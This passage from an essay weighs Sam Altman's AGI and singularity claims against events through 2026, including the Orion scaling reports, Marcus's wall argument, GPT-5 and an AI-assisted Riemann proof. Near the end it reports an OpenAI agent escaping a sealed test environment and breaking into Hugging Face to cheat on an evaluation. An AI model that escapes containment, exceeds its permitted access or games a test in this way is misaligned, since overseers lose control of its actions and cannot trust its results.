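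To show that the posts were insincere, a critic would need evidence that Altman privately thought something else, such as an email from January 2025 telling a colleague that AGI was decades away. None of these critics offers such evidence, though they do have evidence about his honesty in general. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz asked whether he could be trusted in the title of their 16,000-word New Yorker investigation, which they discussed in an interview with Lawfare. Marcus, in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, said the investigation greatly strengthened the case that he shouldn't be trusted. A reader who accepts that should give less weight to everything Altman says, but still won't know what he believed about the singularity when he wrote his six-word story about it.

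The best evidence that Altman is sincere is that he has written the same thing in plain prose for years, although a good salesman would also be consistent. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), a study of how ChatGPT became so hyped, quotes him in February 2023 calling the transition to superintelligence "perhaps the most important—and hopeful, and scary—project in human history".

The commercial motive is much easier to establish. In "Reflections" Altman wrote that OpenAI's founders had no idea they would need "such a crazy amount of capital". "The Intelligence Age" came out about a week before the company announced its $6.6 billion funding round, and the "twitter hype" post came the same week as Stargate, a plan for a claimed $500 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure. According to BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence*, OpenAI and Microsoft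 had also jointly defined AGI as AI that could generate at least $100 billion in profits, at which point Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology.

In *AI Hype machine*, jsr6720 quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who suggest that what AI leaders say can change depending on what they need to raise money for. Their example is Ilya Sutskever, who had an incentive to talk up scaling while at OpenAI. He later founded a company with far less capital and began to talk about running out of data for pre-training.

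Marcus has a similar theory, that Altman turns to hype to change the subject when he is in trouble. "There is no wall" fits the theory, since Altman posted it amid reports that OpenAI's next model was a disappointment. The six-word story fits less clearly. It came after months of reports that OpenAI and other labs were struggling to improve their models, but also two weeks after o3's impressive scores. Because good and bad news arrived together, the theory could be made to fit almost any post.

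However, a motive to promote OpenAI doesn't show that the posts worked. Nobody has identified an investor who put money into OpenAI because of a post on X, and people investing billions can ask to see its finances and models. The posts may have done more to attract press coverage, subscribers and job applicants, though this is a guess.

Some readers came to believe something false because of the posts. Nolan reported that fans had taken teasers from OpenAI's employees as a sign that the company had reached AGI, and Altman probably wouldn't have denied it otherwise. Ruthenis admitted to believing for a while that something might be happening. Jokes can also turn into claims as people repeat them. Lockwood, in notes on AI predictions, records that Altman "claimed AGI had been achieved internally in 2024". This is apparently the Reddit joke of September 2023, with the wrong year and without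 Altman's statement that he was joking. Chubby remembered Altman saying that superintelligence was only a few thousand days away, but he had said only that it might be.

In each case, someone other than Altman added the false part. He is partly to blame because he kept posting hints to an audience he knew would do this, having seen it happen in 2023.

### Altman's defence

Altman's defenders can point out that he often lowered expectations when he could have said nothing. In his post of 20 January, he flatly denied rumours that were flattering to his company. He had already been playing down AGI before then. Lee (2025), in *Wall Street needs to prepare for an AI winter*, reported him saying that OpenAI would reach AGI but that it would "matter much less" than some people had thought, and that superintelligence, the real disruption, was further away.

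A sceptic will notice that this also makes it easier to announce AGI one day without having changed much. The January denial also came late, sixteen days after the six-word story, when OpenAI had already received whatever attention the excitement would bring. Even so, someone who only wanted hype would not have told people to cut their expectations by a factor of a hundred.

The other defence is that jokes are not forecasts. This is reasonable for the strawberries and the Reddit comment, neither of which should have changed anyone's plans, but less convincing for the six-word story, because Altman made a similar claim in earnest on his blog within two days. The defence is also suspiciously convenient, since fans can later call a joke a hint if it comes true.

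Altman was more direct in September 2026, when he asked readers of Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) to "take our word for it" that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". Karpf had advised against taking his word two years earlier, but this was a plain prediction that people could soon check.

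## Whether the posts were right about the wall and the singularity

Two years of results are enough to test "there is no wall" and "near the singularity", once a reader decides what each one means. The first is easier to test because Altman seemed to be answering particular news stories about a model that has since come out.

### The Orion reports

In the days before the post, three news organisations reported that OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, was a disappointment. The Information was first, reporting that OpenAI was changing strategy because its GPT models were improving more slowly. *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, published by The Decoder, relayed reports that the step from GPT-4 to Orion was much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and that Orion was not consistently better than its predecessor at programming.

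Bloomberg followed on 13 November, the day before Altman posted. Its article, which NDTV also ran, cited two people who said that Orion had missed the performance OpenAI wanted. By late summer, the model was still falling short on coding questions it had not trained on, partly because it had too little code to learn from. Google's next Gemini model was also below internal expectations. Anthropic had trained a model called Claude 3.5 Opus, which beat the older version, but by less than its size and cost warranted.

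Ilya Sutskever made the best-known remark when he told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*). "The 2010s were the age of scaling," he said, and now everyone was looking for the next thing. The admission was notable because he had been one of scaling's early champions, although his new company was working on an alternative.

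Most of the sources were anonymous, but they described the same problem at three companies, so it was probably real. It doesn't show that the scaling laws had stopped holding, because under a power law each improvement costs far more than the last, and training runs that are expensive enough will be poor value for money. Bloomberg and Reuters reported that people had hoped for a better model than Orion, but not whether Orion was worse at predicting text than the law implied.

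Hu and Tong also reported that researchers were trying to get past the wall with test-time compute, which means giving a model more computing power while it answers, for example by having it generate several solutions and choose the best. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. OpenAI was already using the technique in o1.

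### "If I am wrong, where is GPT-5?"

Marcus saw the reports as vindication. In *CONFIRMED*, he declared that scaling was running out and that even Altman was perhaps starting to see it. Altman posted "there is no wall" a few days later.

The argument dates from Marcus's 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, written when GPT-3 was perhaps the best-known AI system. He pointed out that scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, and that a model can improve at that without understanding what it reads. He and the computer scientist Ernie Davis had given GPT-3 a story in which someone with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued it by having the person drink the mixture and die. Marcus cited research in which even larger models had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also called the scaling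 laws "mere observations that might not hold forever". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said much the same in November 2024, though he was betting that they would hold.

Marcus proposed combining neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, with symbolic AI, in which a program applies explicit rules to symbols, as in algebra. His evidence included a 2021 competition in the dungeon game NetHack, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by a score of 3 to 1.

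Altman responded in 2022 by posting, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." Marcus took this to be about him, probably correctly. His essay's suggestion that deep learning might already be near the point of diminishing returns was premature, since GPT-4 came out a year later and was much better than GPT-3.

By November 2024 he had stronger evidence. In a reply to Altman, which O'Toole preserved, he wrote that several companies were seeing diminishing returns "exactly as I warned in 2022" and asked, "If I am wrong, where is GPT-5?" The question was reasonable because OpenAI numbered its big advances, although Altman had already told Reddit users that GPT-5 would not arrive that year. But the absence of GPT-5 could show at most that one method was in trouble.

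### What the post denied

The Orion stories supported the claim that larger pre-training runs were giving smaller gains, but "hitting a wall" suggests that AI progress as a whole is stopping. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* objected to inferring the second from the first, because pre-training is only one part of developing an AI. If Altman was denying the slowdown in pre-training, he was contradicting Sutskever and several people who knew about Orion, but if he meant that AI would keep improving by other routes, he was agreeing with Reuters.

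Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that progress would continue that December, just after o3 scored highly on the ARC puzzles. In the passage Willison (2024) quotes, Clark accepts that the wall was real "in a very narrow sense", since larger models were gaining less on hard tests than earlier ones had. But he thought scaling was continuing, and perhaps speeding up, because labs could now add computing power both during training and while a model worked on an answer.

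Clark was right about where the progress would come from, but he stretched the word "scaling" a little. The 2020 scaling laws covered bigger models, more text and more computing power for training. A lab that turns to longer reasoning because bigger models disappoint is scaling something else. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, agreed that test-time compute was the next big thing, "at least for a while". He noticed that everyone was demonstrating it on mathematics and coding, where a computer can generate and check large numbers of examples, and expected it to do worse in the open-ended real world.

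### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In February 2025 Altman posted an unusually clear roadmap on X. Orion would come out as GPT-4.5, OpenAI's last model that did not reason at length before answering, and GPT-5 would be a system combining several of the company's technologies, including o3. Marcus and Stanford's language-processing group read this as an admission that simply making models bigger had stopped working.

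GPT-4.5 showed that larger pre-training runs still improved OpenAI's models. By OpenAI's figures, it answered 71% of a set of graduate-level science questions, against 54% for GPT-4o, and 37% of the problems from a mathematics competition, against 9%. But o3-mini, a far cheaper reasoning model that OpenAI had released a month earlier, scored 80% and 87% on the same tests. These results favored spending on reasoning models over larger pre-training runs, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers that July.

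Many researchers shared Marcus's doubts. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is evidence against the view that scale alone will lead to AGI. It is little evidence for or against Altman's post, because someone can believe AGI needs new ideas and expect researchers to find them. It's unclear whether respondents counted reasoning models, which were then six months old, as a current approach.

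GPT-5 arrived on 7 August 2025, nearly nine months after Marcus asked where it was. It was mainly a fast model and a reasoning model, with a switch that chose between them, and Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less computing power to train it than to train GPT-4.5. The launch went badly. The switch broke on the first day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", and many users missed the friendlier GPT-4o. People had also expected far too much, for which Altman deserves some of the blame. These problems had little to do with whether AI progress had hit a wall.

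Marcus could fairly say that GPT-5 had not come from scaling as people understood it in 2022. He added in *How to Rethink A.I.*, in The New York Times, that Grok 4, from Musk's company, had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 but was only moderately better.

### The Riemann hypothesis

By late 2026 it was clear that AI progress had not stopped in 2024. When Altman denied that there was a wall, the best models could solve less than 2% of the problems in FrontierMath. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been the most famous open problem in mathematics.

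The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its library declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. In an account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting and found the right place to apply them. He says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", with suggestions that left him in awe.

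Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubted that current AI could have done it alone. He compared it to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and led to little else. (He also complained that the proof was 250,000 pages long. Alpöge later admitted that this figure was a joke and that the real one was about 60,000, which is admittedly still rather long.)

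Anthropic's record partly supports Marcus's point about human guidance. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But the attempt produced a new result as an "unintended byproduct", which Alpöge and a colleague then studied. So Claude had needed an expert to get to the hypothesis, but it could already find new mathematics without being asked.

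### Marcus's defence

Marcus now says that people have misremembered his 2022 essay. In a May 2026 X post, he wrote that it was never about AI's upper limits (Marcus, 2026). He said he had argued that scaling pure language models would not lead to AGI and that the field would need symbolic tools, and he called the essay's substance "100% correct". He gave a similar summary in an interview with Communications of the ACM, and the essay does recommend hybrids at length. But "100%" is generous, because the essay also says that scaling might already be faltering. That was premature, and Marcus himself wrote in the New York Times that scaling "worked for a while".

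Marcus's main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose source code leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he found at its centre a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, much of it a big IF-THEN conditional that symbolic AI's founders would have recognised. He concluded that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling" but because it is neurosymbolic, meaning it combines a neural network with symbolic rules.

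The file doesn't show what made Claude Code better. To find out, someone would have to put an old model inside the same rules, or a new model inside simpler ones, and compare the results. A commenter who agreed with Marcus weakened his argument by pointing out that the checks on GPT-3's output already relied on simple string matching. If GPT-3 with a filter was neurosymbolic too, then being neurosymbolic can't be why Claude Code is so much more useful.

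The Riemann proof fits Marcus's argument better. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years writing in Lean. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods that depend on checking would help mathematics more than other fields, and this may be his best prediction. But Lean mainly checks proofs, and someone still has to think of them. Alpöge says many of the surprising ideas came from Claude.

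Other prominent researchers think Marcus's remedy is wrong. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, is known for "the bitter lesson", the observation that general methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. Scientific American quotes him as saying that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element "is probably a mistake".

Marcus was right that the labs would need more than bigger models and more text, but he has not shown that they needed symbolic methods. Of the things the labs added, training models to reason did the most to improve on GPT-4.5. Ordinary programs often check the answers during that training, but a neural network does the reasoning.

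### From "near" to "in"

Altman became steadily more confident that the singularity had begun. In January 2025 he wrote that it was near and that he could not tell which side of it he was on. That June his essay "The Gentle Singularity" began, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In July 2026 he told the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and added, "This is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*).

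An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return, and a traveller might cross one without noticing. The image fits the six-word story, which Altman had said could be about the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment in the takeoff happens. Five months later he was sure that the moment had passed, though he could have said that he still didn't know when it happened.

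The singularity Altman was announcing had also become milder. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, cite Vinge's 1993 definition, in which people can no longer predict or control progress because machines have overtaken human intelligence and started improving themselves. In Altman's essay the singularity happens "bit by bit", wonders become routine, and people in the 2030s still love their families and swim in lakes. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that this version begins while people are still in charge and daily life seems normal, so each new ability can count as another sign that it has arrived. Altman's version is harder to disprove than Vinge's because it is hard to distinguish from AI improving over a long period.

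The essay is more useful than the posts because it includes some forecasts that events could contradict. Altman expected 2026 to bring systems that "can figure out novel insights", and the summer and autumn's results in mathematics are enough to count that forecast as correct. He thought robots that do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. He also said AI tools were already helping people build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

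In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz objected to the word "gentle" but didn't much dispute that superintelligence was close. Altman had found the world less weird than he expected, but Mowshowitz thought the weirdness would come from building superintelligence, not from being close to building it. He noted that people already loved their families and swam in lakes in 1000 BCE, so Altman's promise that people in the 2030s would still do so amounted to saying that they would be alive.

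Mowshowitz was harder on Altman's plan for getting there safely. The essay proposes first solving the alignment problem, which means making sure AI systems reliably do what people collectively want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Altman trusts society to adapt after that. Mowshowitz replied that the essay never explained how to solve alignment, or why society would be resilient once the smartest minds in it were AIs, though Altman may have good answers. Past technologies were tools, and people found new work to do with them, but an AI that is better at everything would do the new work too.

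### Whether AI is improving itself

Altman used the phrase "in the singularity" days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, did not think this was the singularity, because the models were pursuing a task that people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down.

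Riemer and Peter, who write for the University of Sydney, argue that today's systems can't improve themselves at all. A model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. Making a smarter model takes another training run, which people have to start. This is correct, but it's an odd standard for self-improvement. An AI that designed a better successor would be improving AI in the way Vinge feared, even if it never changed its own parameters and a person started the training run.

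They also argue that human and machine intelligence are too different to rank, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. If they are right, there is no answer to whether machines have surpassed us, which is a problem for both Altman's claim and a flat denial of it.

The more useful question is whether AI can do AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should work on anything a computer can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI". A direct test would be to ask a model to invent a training method as good as a recent human one it had not seen. Training methods are harder to check than proofs, which Lean can check without any experiment. In 2024, a training run for a large model could already cost tens of millions of dollars and take months, according to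 Hu and Tong.

AI could speed up research a great deal without passing such a test, by writing code and running experiments for people who supply the ideas. That is roughly what Altman meant by "larval". But a takeoff of the kind Vinge described needs AI that can find the ideas itself. Claude found some ideas for the Riemann proof, but that was in mathematics, and an expert had chosen the approach.

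Altman has a better case on the other part of Vinge's definition, that progress becomes too fast to predict. A week before Alpöge released his proof, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a solution to the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035, and in July they had still expected it in the 2040s. Mowshowitz cautions that many of them rarely update their forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026.
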